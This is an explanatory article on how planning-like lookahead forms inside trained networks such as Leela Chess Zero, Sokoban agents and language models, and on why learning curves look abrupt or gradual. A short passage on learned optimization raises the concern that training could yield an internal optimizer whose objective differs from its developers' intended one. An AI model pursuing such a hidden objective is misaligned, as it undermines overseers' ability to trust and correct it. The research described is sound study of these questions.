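# Gradual and abrupt emergence of planning inside trained neural networks

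## What internal lookahead is and what it means for it to emerge gradually or abruptly

Internal lookahead is computation inside a neural network about future moves, states or words that affects the network's current output. Researchers have found signs of it in networks that play chess, play Sokoban or solve mazes, and in language models, although nobody programmed a planning algorithm into any of them. It is less clear whether the ability emerges gradually or abruptly during training, and what either would imply about planning itself.

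A chess puzzle illustrates internal lookahead. White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black's one reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. Without the rook move, the knight move just loses a knight. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) gave this puzzle and thousands like it to the neural network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, without the search program that the full engine uses to try out continuations. The network takes in a board and returns a probability for each legal move in a single pass, and it still picks the knight move. Playing this way, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

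The right answer alone doesn't show how the network found it. The network may have worked out the rook move and preferred the knight move because of it, or it may have learned many patterns in training, including one that favours knight sacrifices in similar positions. Jenner and colleagues examined the network's internal activity and concluded that lookahead plays a part. Nearly all research on the subject requires looking inside the network for the same reason.

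### Lookahead, search and planning

Lookahead requires only one line of play. If activity that represents the rook move contributes to the choice of the knight move, the network looks ahead, even if it never represents an alternative. Search requires the network to work out several possible futures, compare them and choose among them. Jenner and colleagues tested Leela for lookahead but did not test whether it compares lines.

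Planning is harder to pin down. In reinforcement learning, where a program (the "agent") learns from rewards, researchers have mostly kept the word for agents with an explicit world model, a component that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to know whether an agent without such a component could plan, so they needed a definition that did not rule it out from the start. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets and can ruin the level with one bad push. A plan, for them, is a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans if it meets three conditions:

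1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. Its plans influence what it does.

How the agent makes the predictions does not matter under this definition. Bush and colleagues point out that it is close to older usage, since classical AI treats planning as a search for actions that lead to a goal, and neuroscientists have defined planning as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

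Evaluation is the hardest requirement to meet. A network that encodes "rook to h4" and moves its knight accordingly has something like a plan and acts on it, but it may never have evaluated that plan. In Sokoban, an agent that evaluates plans might first encode a short route for a box, then switch to a longer one before moving because the short route is blocked.

Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so lookahead in them concerns later words. Internal lookahead happens in the network's activity, unlike a plan the model writes out as text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two requirements for it. An early internal representation must cause a specific later word, which they call forward planning, and must also shape the words in between so that they lead up to it, which they call backward planning. A model that completes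 "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" meets both requirements if an early representation of "accountant" causes it to produce both words.

Few networks have passed all of these tests, so it is useful to have the looser term "planning-like computation", which covers lookahead and search inside a network, whether or not the network plans in the full sense. A "plan representation" is internal activity that encodes a future action or word and causally influences what the network does.

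### How researchers look inside

A neural network takes its input as a list of numbers and processes it in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values, called weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result on. These intermediate results are the network's activations, and one run from input to output is a forward pass. Leela's network has 15 layers, so any lookahead it performs must fit within 15 stages of processing.

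Leela's network is also a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for every position in its input, such as each token in a text or, in Leela's case, each square of the board. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer adds its results to those lists, and components called attention heads carry information from one position to another. So a researcher can ask specific questions, such as whether the activations for square h4 after layer 10 contain information about a future rook move.

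During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with a target or a reward and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have done better. Leela's developers trained this network on the results of an earlier version that did run a search program, so it had the products of search to imitate, but nobody gave it a procedure for searching. Researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, at several points during training so that they can later see what had formed by each point.

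Researchers mainly use four tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one piece of information from the network's activations. In the simplest case, it multiplies the activations h by a table of weights W, adds a constant b, and turns Wh + b into a probability for each possible answer. The researcher trains it on positions where the answer is known and tests it on new ones. Jenner and colleagues' probe predicted the network's own best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

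That number doesn't mean much without a comparison. The best move follows from the position, so a powerful enough classifier could compute it from any activations that preserve the position. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and by training the same probe in settings where it should fail. Jenner and colleagues' probe scored only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. Bush and colleagues trained theirs on the raw Sokoban board as well as on the agent's activity. Barez and colleagues describe a further check, which trains the probe on random labels. If a probe does nearly as well in these comparisons, its success is poor evidence about what the network has learned.

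Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance, even though the model does no planning. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had language models complete rhyming couplets and found that a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. When they replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme much. The others took the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout. Ma and Rui raise the possibility that attention copies information about the rhyme to the line break, but nothing later uses it there.

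Their replacement test is activation patching, the second tool. The researcher runs the network on one input, runs it again on an altered input that calls for a different answer, and copies the activations at a single place from one run into the other. The run then continues as normal. If the output changes, those activations carried information that the output depended on. The choice of altered input matters a great deal because if it differs too much from the original, almost all the activations differ too, and a change in the output is not evidence of lookahead in particular. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for tiny changes to the board that altered Leela's choice of move while barely affecting a weaker chess network.

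Ablation is a cruder method. The researcher removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and checks how the network's performance changes. A drop in performance shows that the network needed the component for that task. The network may normally use the component even if performance doesn't drop, because, as Barez and colleagues note, a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network may compensate for the loss.

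In steering, the researcher adds a vector v to the activations, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength, and predicts the effect beforehand. Bush and colleagues took the vector that their probe associated with "the agent will never step here" and added it at every square of the short route to the boxes. They also added a second vector to direct the agent onto the long route. If the agent then takes the long route, this shows that the encoded plan influences its behaviour. Bush and colleagues found that steering fails when α is too large, probably because the activations move outside the range in which the network normally operates. Even when steering succeeds, it doesn't show how the network arrived at the representation.

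### What emerges, and over what range

"Emergence" suggests a single event, but studies of planning measure it over at least four different ranges.

The most natural way to measure emergence is over training time. Bush and colleagues trained their agent for 250 million steps of play, saved a copy after every million steps for the first 50 million, and tested each copy. Because the copies all come from the same network, the tests show when in training it changed.

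Studies of language models usually compare models of different sizes, since intermediate checkpoints are often unavailable. Hanna and Ameisen compared five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Each model is a separate network with its own training run, so the comparison doesn't show an ability developing within one network. The sizes are also far apart. If an ability is weak at 8 billion parameters and strong at 14 billion, we don't know how a 10-billion-parameter model would have performed.

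The layers within a single pass form a third range. In Leela, the accuracy of the probe for the future move mostly rises from layer to layer and peaks after the twelfth. This rise shows how one decision takes shape in a finished network. It is not evidence about how the ability formed in training, though a rising curve can easily give that impression.

The last range is input difficulty. A researcher can hold the network fixed and lengthen the puzzles, from two moves to three, then four, to see whether performance declines gradually or abruptly.

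It also matters what goes on the vertical axis:

- **Depth** is the number of dependent steps that the network can work out internally, without writing them down. Researchers also call this latent planning depth.
- **Reliability** is how often it gets a line of a given depth right.
- **Generality** is how far the ability extends to inputs unlike those in training.
- **Causal use** is how much the network's output depends on its plan representations, as patching, ablation or steering measures it.

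These can develop at different rates. Hanna and Ameisen found that both forward and backward planning improve with model size but that forward planning develops faster, so the size at which "planning" appears depends on which kind one means.

Emergence is gradual when the measured property grows through intermediate values as training or network size increases. It is abrupt when the property goes from nearly absent to near its final level over a small part of the range studied. These terms describe how a property changes over a range, not the network itself. For example, suppose a network learns to find its way through mazes, and its developers save a checkpoint after every million training examples.

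| Training examples (millions) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step mazes solved | 8% | 22% | 39% | 55% | 73% | 90% |
| Longest path solved at least half the time (steps) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Solved two-step mazes where patching the future step changes the output | 2% | 3% | 5% | 82% | 85% | 86% |

Reliability climbs steadily, but causal use jumps from 5% to 82% between the third and fourth checkpoints. A plausible explanation is that the network first relied on a shortcut, such as heading in the general direction of the exit, which solved more mazes as it was refined, and that the network later relied mainly on lookahead. Someone who tested only the network's answers would correctly report gradual emergence, while someone who only patched its activations would correctly report abrupt emergence. Depth stays flat for half of training and then rises one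 step at a time, which a reader could describe as gradual or abrupt.

How sudden the jump in causal use looks also depends on the spacing of the checkpoints. Checkpoints saved every 50,000 examples might have shown intermediate values of 20%, 40% and 60%. The jump would still count as abrupt because it would take up a small part of training, but it would no longer appear to happen in a single step.

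Real networks can show the reverse mismatch, in which a capability appears suddenly although the mechanism behind it has been growing for some time. Barez and colleagues warn of this, and more generally that behaviour and internal mechanism need not change at the same time or equally sharply.

### Planner or not, or more and less of one

Depth, reliability, generality and causal use are all matters of degree, but the word "planner" suggests that a network either is one or isn't. So does an influential definition from AI safety research. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of options, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Planning algorithms are among their examples. They worried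 that training might produce an optimizer whose objective differs from the one its developers trained it on.

Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm inside it, not on its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it runs no search. The person who designed it did the optimizing. The definition therefore reads as a yes-or-no property. A system is an optimizer if it searches over options and scores them against an objective, and not otherwise. Adding more rules of thumb to a network, however good they are, would not bring it closer to being an optimizer.

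Hubinger and colleagues are less strict than that suggests. They concede that no general, precise definition of "optimizer" exists, which makes it hard to check whether a given network is one. They also measure the strength of a search in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options, so optimizers can at least differ from one another in degree. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and described the paper's approach as "very mechanistic". One alternative he mentioned is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which says it makes sense to treat a system as having goals when doing so helps predict what it does. That test is based on behaviour, and a system can meet it to a greater or lesser extent.

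The definitions do not match exactly. Looking ahead along one line of play would not make Leela's network an optimizer, because a single line is not a space of options. An agent that meets Bush and colleagues' three conditions is closer to being an optimizer, but those conditions do not require an explicit objective.

Planners and non-planners may differ in kind or only in degree. A natural kind is a category whose members share properties for a common underlying reason, so that membership supports prediction. If planners form a natural kind, a network that passes a good test for planning should, for that same reason, also tend to cope with unfamiliar positions and improve when given more time to compute. On the spectrum view, planners and non-planners differ only in degree along one or more continuous dimensions. If those dimensions vary independently, a researcher who has measured a network's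 depth still has to measure its generality. The shape of a learning curve doesn't settle the question, because the invented maze network has both a jump, which looks like support for a kind, and a slope, which looks like support for a spectrum.

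## Why learning curves come out sharp or smooth

The same network can produce a sharp or smooth learning curve, depending on how researchers score its answers, how many training runs they average and how often they test it. Other sharp curves come from real changes inside the network. In studies of planning, scoring is especially likely to make gradual improvement look sudden, because a plan usually works only if every step is right.

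### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a puzzle takes n correct steps in a row, and a network gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It then solves the puzzle with probability p^n. For a ten-step puzzle, the numbers look like this:

| Chance of getting a single step right (p) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving the ten-step puzzle (p^10) | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
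| Average number of correct steps before the first error (p/(1−p)) | 4 | 9 | 19 | 99 |

When p, the network's accuracy on single steps, is 0.5, it solves one puzzle in a thousand. Raising p to 0.8 covers most of the distance to perfect accuracy, but the network still fails almost nine puzzles in ten. Between 0.8 and 0.99, its success rate on puzzles rises from 11% to 90%, even though nothing abrupt has happened inside the network.

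The bottom row uses the same p for puzzles of unlimited length and counts how far the network gets before it makes a mistake. This score shows early progress that the success rate misses, but it exaggerates late progress, growing fivefold between p = 0.95 and p = 0.99. A researcher who measures planning depth this way could report a late surge in a network whose single-step accuracy was improving steadily.

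Real steps are rarely independent. If a network fails mainly because it misreads the board at the start, it tends to get all ten steps right or most of them wrong, and its success rate stays closer to p than to p^10. So the formula shows how steep a curve scoring alone could produce, but researchers still have to check whether scoring explains the curve they observed.

The argument over such curves began with language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the jumps in performance came from the researchers' choice of metric. In addition, for example, exact-match scoring gives a model no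 credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they gave credit for each correct digit, performance improved gradually and predictably with model size, Quanta Magazine reported.

That explanation holds for some abilities but not all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) scored checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams by accuracy and by two continuous metrics, the probability the model assigned to the correct answer and the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the model's probabilities. All three began to improve once the model's pre-training loss (its average error in predicting text) fell below the same threshold. Barez and colleagues list further cases in which researchers saw sharp changes in continuous metrics and in internal activity, and conclude that metric choice accounts for only part of what Wei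 and colleagues reported.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues were disputing unpredictability, which disappears if a continuous score rises smoothly. They never said that all-or-nothing scores are wrong. In planning, these scores are often the ones that matter in practice, since a Sokoban player who makes nine good pushes and one fatal one has lost the level. But a jump in such a score is weak evidence that the player's ability improved suddenly.

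### Progress that test scores miss

Even a continuous score can stay flat while the mechanism behind the network's output grows, because the score measures only the output. The best-understood case is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early, fails on new examples for a long time, and then quickly gets good at them too.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered such a network, a one-layer transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but it took about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to get nearly all the other pairs right.

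The finished network adds a and b by rotation. It turns a into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number, and does the same with b. It then combines the two into the angle for a + b, using the trigonometric identities for the sine and cosine of a sum. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

One circle is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. With k = 35, that same wrong answer scores −0.99. Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse, while deleting everything else made it perform slightly better.

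Once they knew what the finished circuit looked like, they could search for it in earlier checkpoints. They used two measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the network's error when the researchers keep only the five frequencies in its output. It falls as the circuit improves.
- **Excluded loss** is its error on the training pairs when they remove those five frequencies. A network that has merely memorized the pairs hardly needs them, so this loss rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit.

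For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training data. From then until epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. The circuit was forming throughout this period, but the memorized answers still interfered with it on new pairs. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the network shed the memorized answers, and test loss fell sharply only then.

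Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, pushed the network to drop memorization, because the generalizing circuit does the same job with smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the network never grokked. With much more training data, training and test loss fell together.

So a sudden improvement on new puzzles would not show that a network had suddenly learned to plan. For planning, the nearest equivalents of these two measures are the accuracy of a probe for future moves and the effect of patching them, both measured at every checkpoint. But Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after analysing the finished network in detail, and could not use them to predict when the jump would come. Barez and colleagues find the same limitation in nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede behavioural ones. They also warn that grokking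 experiments, which make thousands of passes over tiny datasets, differ greatly from language model training.

### Barriers and missing pieces

In Nanda and colleagues' network, the new solution developed steadily alongside the old one. A network can also get stuck in a poor solution, make no progress at all, and then leave it abruptly.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, studied this in about the simplest network that allows it, with three layers of weights and no non-linear functions. The network had to learn two features of its data, one slightly stronger than the other. Training minimized the prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. If λ is the strength with which the network has learned a feature, the penalty in a three-layer network grows as λ^(2/3), which is steepest near zero. Learning a tiny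 amount of a feature therefore raises the penalty more than it lowers the error, and learning more reduces the total only beyond a certain strength. A network that hasn't learned the feature is in a valley surrounded by a ridge, and small downhill steps won't take it to the deeper valley that may be on the other side.

Noise can carry the network over the ridge. Training computes each adjustment from a small random batch of examples, so the adjustments fluctuate, and eventually a run of them pushes the network across. From random starting weights, Ersoy and Wiesner's network learned both features in about 10 epochs. When they started it in the valley where it had learned only the stronger feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs, then abruptly learned the second. Starting with neither feature, it needed more than 10,000 epochs and two separate jumps to learn both.

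The waiting times followed a law that chemists use for reaction rates:

ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE/T

Here τ is the average escape time, τ₀ is a constant, ΔE is the effective height of the ridge and T is the amount of noise. The noise is proportional to the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) divided by the batch size. Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate tenfold, and the logarithm of the escape time closely followed the predicted straight line (R² = 0.991). Because the dependence is exponential, a modest change in training settings could delay a jump from early in training until after the developers have stopped.

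This shows that barriers can produce long plateaus and sudden jumps, but it is much weaker evidence that they usually do. Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately put their networks in the valleys, and the network that started from random weights didn't get trapped. A linear network also can't memorize its training examples, which is half of what happens in ordinary grokking. Ersoy and Wiesner argue that the mechanism extends to non-linear networks, but their evidence for this is only qualitative. One rival account attributes grokking to a different kind of barrier, in which few settings of the weights lead to the better solution. Another reports no such barrier and compares grokking to the slow settling of glass. Ersoy and Wiesner themselves suspect that "grokking" covers several different processes.

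Language models also show real internal jumps, which a different explanation may be enough to account for. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked small skills, such as continuing a repeated sequence, in Pythia, a family of models with many public checkpoints. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability on an ordinary scale can hide early progress, since a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 is barely visible, but they also tested the models' internals. When they imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads (which earlier tokens each head draws on) from the checkpoint after the jump on the one before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the skill.

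Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of 16 random bits to see why attention patterns might arrive suddenly. Each output bit depended on three of the input bits, and was 1 if an odd number of those three were 1. Knowing only two of the three doesn't help predict the output, because the third is equally likely to make the count odd or even. A network that attends to only some of the right bits therefore predicts no better than chance, and training has little to build on until the network attends to all three. When the researchers biased the attention towards the correct bits from the start, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

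Planning may sometimes be like this. A network can't use the middle of a route until it can connect it to the first move, which could be relevant to why networks learn to find paths through star-shaped graphs in two stages.

### Averages over skills and runs

A transformer in the 16-bit experiment learns 16 of these patterns, one for each output bit, at different times, so its total loss falls in visible steps. A language model learns far more skills. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which each skill arrives abruptly, but rarer ones arrive later because they appear less often in the training data. The drops then spread across all of training and add up to a smooth curve. A smooth overall loss is therefore not evidence that the model learned planning, or any other single skill, gradually.

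A single network can also learn some skills abruptly and others gradually. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained small transformers on algebra problems whose symbols changed meaning from one problem to the next. The networks abruptly learned to copy an answer from earlier in the problem, then gradually improved at recognizing the identity element (the one that leaves others unchanged, as 0 does in addition) and at ruling out impossible answers. This order was the same across training runs, and Todd and colleagues suggest that the later skills build on copying. On a benchmark that mixed all these skills, the shape of the learning curve would depend on the mixture.

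Averaging over training runs causes a similar problem. Each run begins from random weights, set by a number called the seed, and sometimes the seed determines whether the network learns a skill. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, some networks could do it and others mostly couldn't, with few in between. Larger networks were more likely to succeed. The average score therefore rose fairly smoothly with size, while the most common score jumped from low to high. Training only one network per size could have produced either curve, depending on the seeds.

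The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which is continuous, so exact-match scoring did not cause the split. They found one change with size that was abrupt across the whole population: no network with fewer than three layers could do the longer sums, while some with three layers did very well. But most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, so a researcher testing a single series of models could easily have misplaced the threshold.

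An experiment on English grammar shows how an average score can hide differences between networks. The networks had to turn statements into questions, and their training examples fitted both the correct rule and a cruder one based on word order. Most three-layer networks scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had completely learned the wrong rule. An average of 70% could therefore describe either a population of inconsistent networks or one in which seven in ten had mastered the correct rule and the rest had learned the wrong one.

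Baherwani and colleagues found the same dependence on the random seed in the Pythia models, using ten seeds at each of five sizes. The models learned to continue a repeated sequence at widely varying times, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

Many gradual changes can also add up to a sharp one. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads slowly became better at copying from earlier in the text, and their combined effect on the output rose steeply, though no single head was responsible for the jump.

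### Gaps between measurements

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined three language models of about a billion parameters at roughly ten training checkpoints each. In one of them, OLMo 1B, the share of attention heads that look mainly at the first token of the text rose from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition, but the two checkpoints came after 117 billion and 264 billion tokens of training, so the share could have risen evenly over the 147 billion tokens between them.

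The choice of axis partly determines whether that would still count as abrupt. The gap is about 5% of the training run, but about 11% of the range on a logarithmic axis, which suits checkpoints spaced as Xu's were. The Pythia checkpoints that Baherwani and colleagues used are mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so a leap between two consecutive ones took at most 0.7% of training. Bush and colleagues' early Sokoban checkpoints can narrow down the timing of a change even further.

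The wide gaps between model sizes also make the scoring problem worse. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) notes that a few widely spaced points on a curve like x^n are enough to give the appearance of emergence. For example, three models that get each step right with probability 0.5, 0.8 and 0.99 will solve about 0.1%, 11% and 90% of ten-step puzzles. The largest model looks like a different kind of system, although a model with single-step accuracy halfway between the last two would solve about a third.

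### What a claim of abrupt emergence needs

A report that planning emerged abruptly is much stronger if the researchers have done four things:

1. **Used a continuous score** alongside the success rate, such as the log-probability of the correct move, so that readers can see whether single steps were improving all along.
2. **Sampled densely around the rise**, with several checkpoints or sizes in the stretch where the change seems to happen.
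3. **Trained several seeds and plotted each run separately.** If the runs jump at different times, their average will look gradual. If only some of them ever jump, the result for one network says little about the next.
4. **Measured the mechanism as well as the behaviour**, for example by patching plan representations at each checkpoint. Without this, a jump in the score could come from something other than planning. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a jump on a multiple-choice exam came mostly from models learning the answer format.

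Zhilin Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends plotting such measures together throughout training. It treats "phase transition" as only a qualitative description unless researchers name the quantity that is supposed to change.

Small networks that play games or solve mazes take little compute to train, so experiments on them can meet all four conditions. Large language models take too much compute for this, mainly because of the third condition. Hanna and Ameisen's comparison had one training run at each size, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of the random seed. Zhao and colleagues reduced the compute needed by taking a finished language model, randomizing only its last layers and retraining it 80 times. This samples some of the variation between runs but keeps most of what the model learned the first time.

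## Lookahead inside a trained chess network

Since Jenner and colleagues found evidence of lookahead in Leela's chess network, other researchers have studied how far this lookahead extends and how much it affects the network's moves.

### Finding positions that call for lookahead

In many chess positions a rule of thumb is enough to find a good move, so tests on those positions would reveal little about lookahead. Jenner and colleagues therefore started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed the easy ones using a much weaker network, which has 390,000 parameters compared with Leela's 109 million. They discarded a puzzle if the weaker network gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, because otherwise there would be no single future move to look for. About 22,500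 puzzles remained.

To make the altered boards for activation patching, a program tried a few hundred small changes to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and kept one that changed Leela's output but not the weaker network's. Adding an enemy pawn that guards the square where White wants to move would usually fail this test, because it would change the weaker network's output too.

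### One puzzle, square by square

The knight puzzle described earlier has three moves, counting each side's turn separately: the knight goes to g6, Black captures, and the rook gives mate on h4. The altered board differs slightly on h6.

Jenner and colleagues patched every square in every layer, one at a time. In the early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect, as it had to, because the two inputs differ only on that square. In the late layers, patching g6 had the largest effect, which is also unsurprising because Leela scores each move using only the final activations of the squares where the piece starts and lands.

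In between, h4 became important because the rook will mate there two turns later. The two boards are identical on h4, and the knight move doesn't involve that square.

The same pattern appeared across the whole set of puzzles. The researchers measured each patch by how much it reduced the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. As a demanding comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than that one, the altered square and the first move's landing square. Those maxima averaged 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

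Information about h4 has to reach g6 to affect the knight move. When Jenner and colleagues patched Leela's 360 attention heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares, which set how much information passes from one square to another. In 30% of puzzles, L12H12's largest weight linked the third move's landing square to the first move's, carrying information from the third to the first. In the knight puzzle, that weight links h4 to g6. Setting this single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to cut a move's probability from 50% to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

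Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the future move. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's landing square, except back to the rook's starting square. The network could then still represent the move, but not what the rook would attack afterwards. In puzzles whose winning line continues beyond the third move, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

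The design of their probe copies L12H12. If h₁ is the list of activations at the first move's landing square and h_y the list at some other square y, the probe gives y the score

h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h₁ + c

where training sets the tables U and V and the constant c. The square with the highest score is the probe's prediction for where the third move will land. This is the probe that reached 92% accuracy.

In the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would have been only suggestive. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often ruined Leela's play, but so did random changes. The group also had no experiment in which inserting a different future move made the network switch to the matching first move. Bush and colleagues' steering of their Sokoban agent comes closer to such a test.

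### What the averages leave out

Jenner told Filan that the effects were large where they appeared but that some puzzles showed none. The type of puzzle accounts for part of this variation. The effects are generally much stronger when the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved, which happens in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. In the other 17% of filtered puzzles, the link from the third move to the first matters less than L12H12's remaining weights combined, so the head may be doing something else. The average of 1.88 therefore applies to a set made up mostly of sacrifices, not to Leela's play in general.

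Jenner and colleagues also did not settle how the network uses the future move. It might represent an attractive checkmate and then favour moves that prepare it, or it might start from each possible move and work out a good follow-up. Either method would make h4 important, but only the second resembles how a chess engine searches.

### Further ahead, and along more than one line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. For the seventh move, Cruz collected about 2,200 puzzles with longer winning lines.

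The strength of a future move's effect on Leela's choice depended on the captures just before it. The table gives the relative effect of patching the square where the future move lands, grouped by what happens in that move and the two before it.

| Future move | Opponent has just captured the player's piece | All three moves land on different squares | Future move captures the piece that has just moved |
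|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Strongest | Intermediate | Weakest |
| Fifth | Strong | Moderate | Barely visible |
| Seventh | Small | Small | Smallest |

The effect weakens gradually as moves get more distant, and Cruz places the seventh move near the limit of what the network can do. Probe accuracy also falls with distance, and for the seventh move it is only slightly better than on a network with random weights. But even at the fifth move, the effect ranges from strong to barely visible depending on the captures, so no single number describes how far ahead Leela looks.

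L12H12 also carries information back from later moves. When the opponent captures the player's piece on the fourth move, the head can link the fifth move's square directly to the first move's. If both the third and fifth moves follow such captures, the fifth often takes precedence. Cruz concludes that the network has learned a general way of handling certain exchanges, which it applies at several distances. Exceptions include a group of five-move puzzles in which the head linked the third move to the first, although Cruz's rule predicted a link from the fifth. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, matters more when it doesn't.

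The table's rows are not perfectly comparable, because Cruz needed a looser difficulty filter to find enough seven-move puzzles. The table also includes only puzzles that Leela solved, so it shows how much a distant move matters when the network succeeds, not how often it succeeds at that distance.

Cruz then tested whether Leela looks ahead along more than one line. Only 609 of about four million puzzles had two clearly separate lines where the network gave each first move a probability of at least 30% and predicted each continuation with high probability. Patching the square of one line's third move often raised the probability of the other line's first move. So a line's later moves affect the choice of first move even when the network also gives an alternative substantial probability.

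This is weaker evidence of search than it may appear, because the probabilities of all legal moves add up to 100%. Lowering one move's score therefore raises the probabilities of the others, even if the network never compares the lines internally. L12H12 appeared to carry information within each line separately. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traced the features that contribute to individual moves in a newer Leela network and found that the pathways for different candidate moves run largely in parallel. Both findings fit a network that assesses several moves side by side and compares them only when it converts their scores into probabilities.

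An informal test by Jenner's group points more directly to the network comparing alternative lines. The group set up positions with two ways to begin a mating sequence and looked at Leela's estimate of its chance of winning. The estimate stayed high when they interfered with one way, but when they interfered with both, it fell by more than the two separate effects combined. Taking the better of two lines, as a search does, would produce this result. But Jenner told Filan that the group tried the test on only a few puzzles and never turned it into a full experiment. Cruz could not determine whether the network's behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

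### A chess player at every layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined what move Leela would choose if its computation stopped early. Each layer adds its results to a running total of activations, so they could set the contributions of all layers after the stopping point to zero and pass the total to the output stage, which chooses the move. This method is called the logit lens. Leela also rescales its activations within every layer, so they kept the later rescaling steps to give the total roughly the form that the output stage normally receives.

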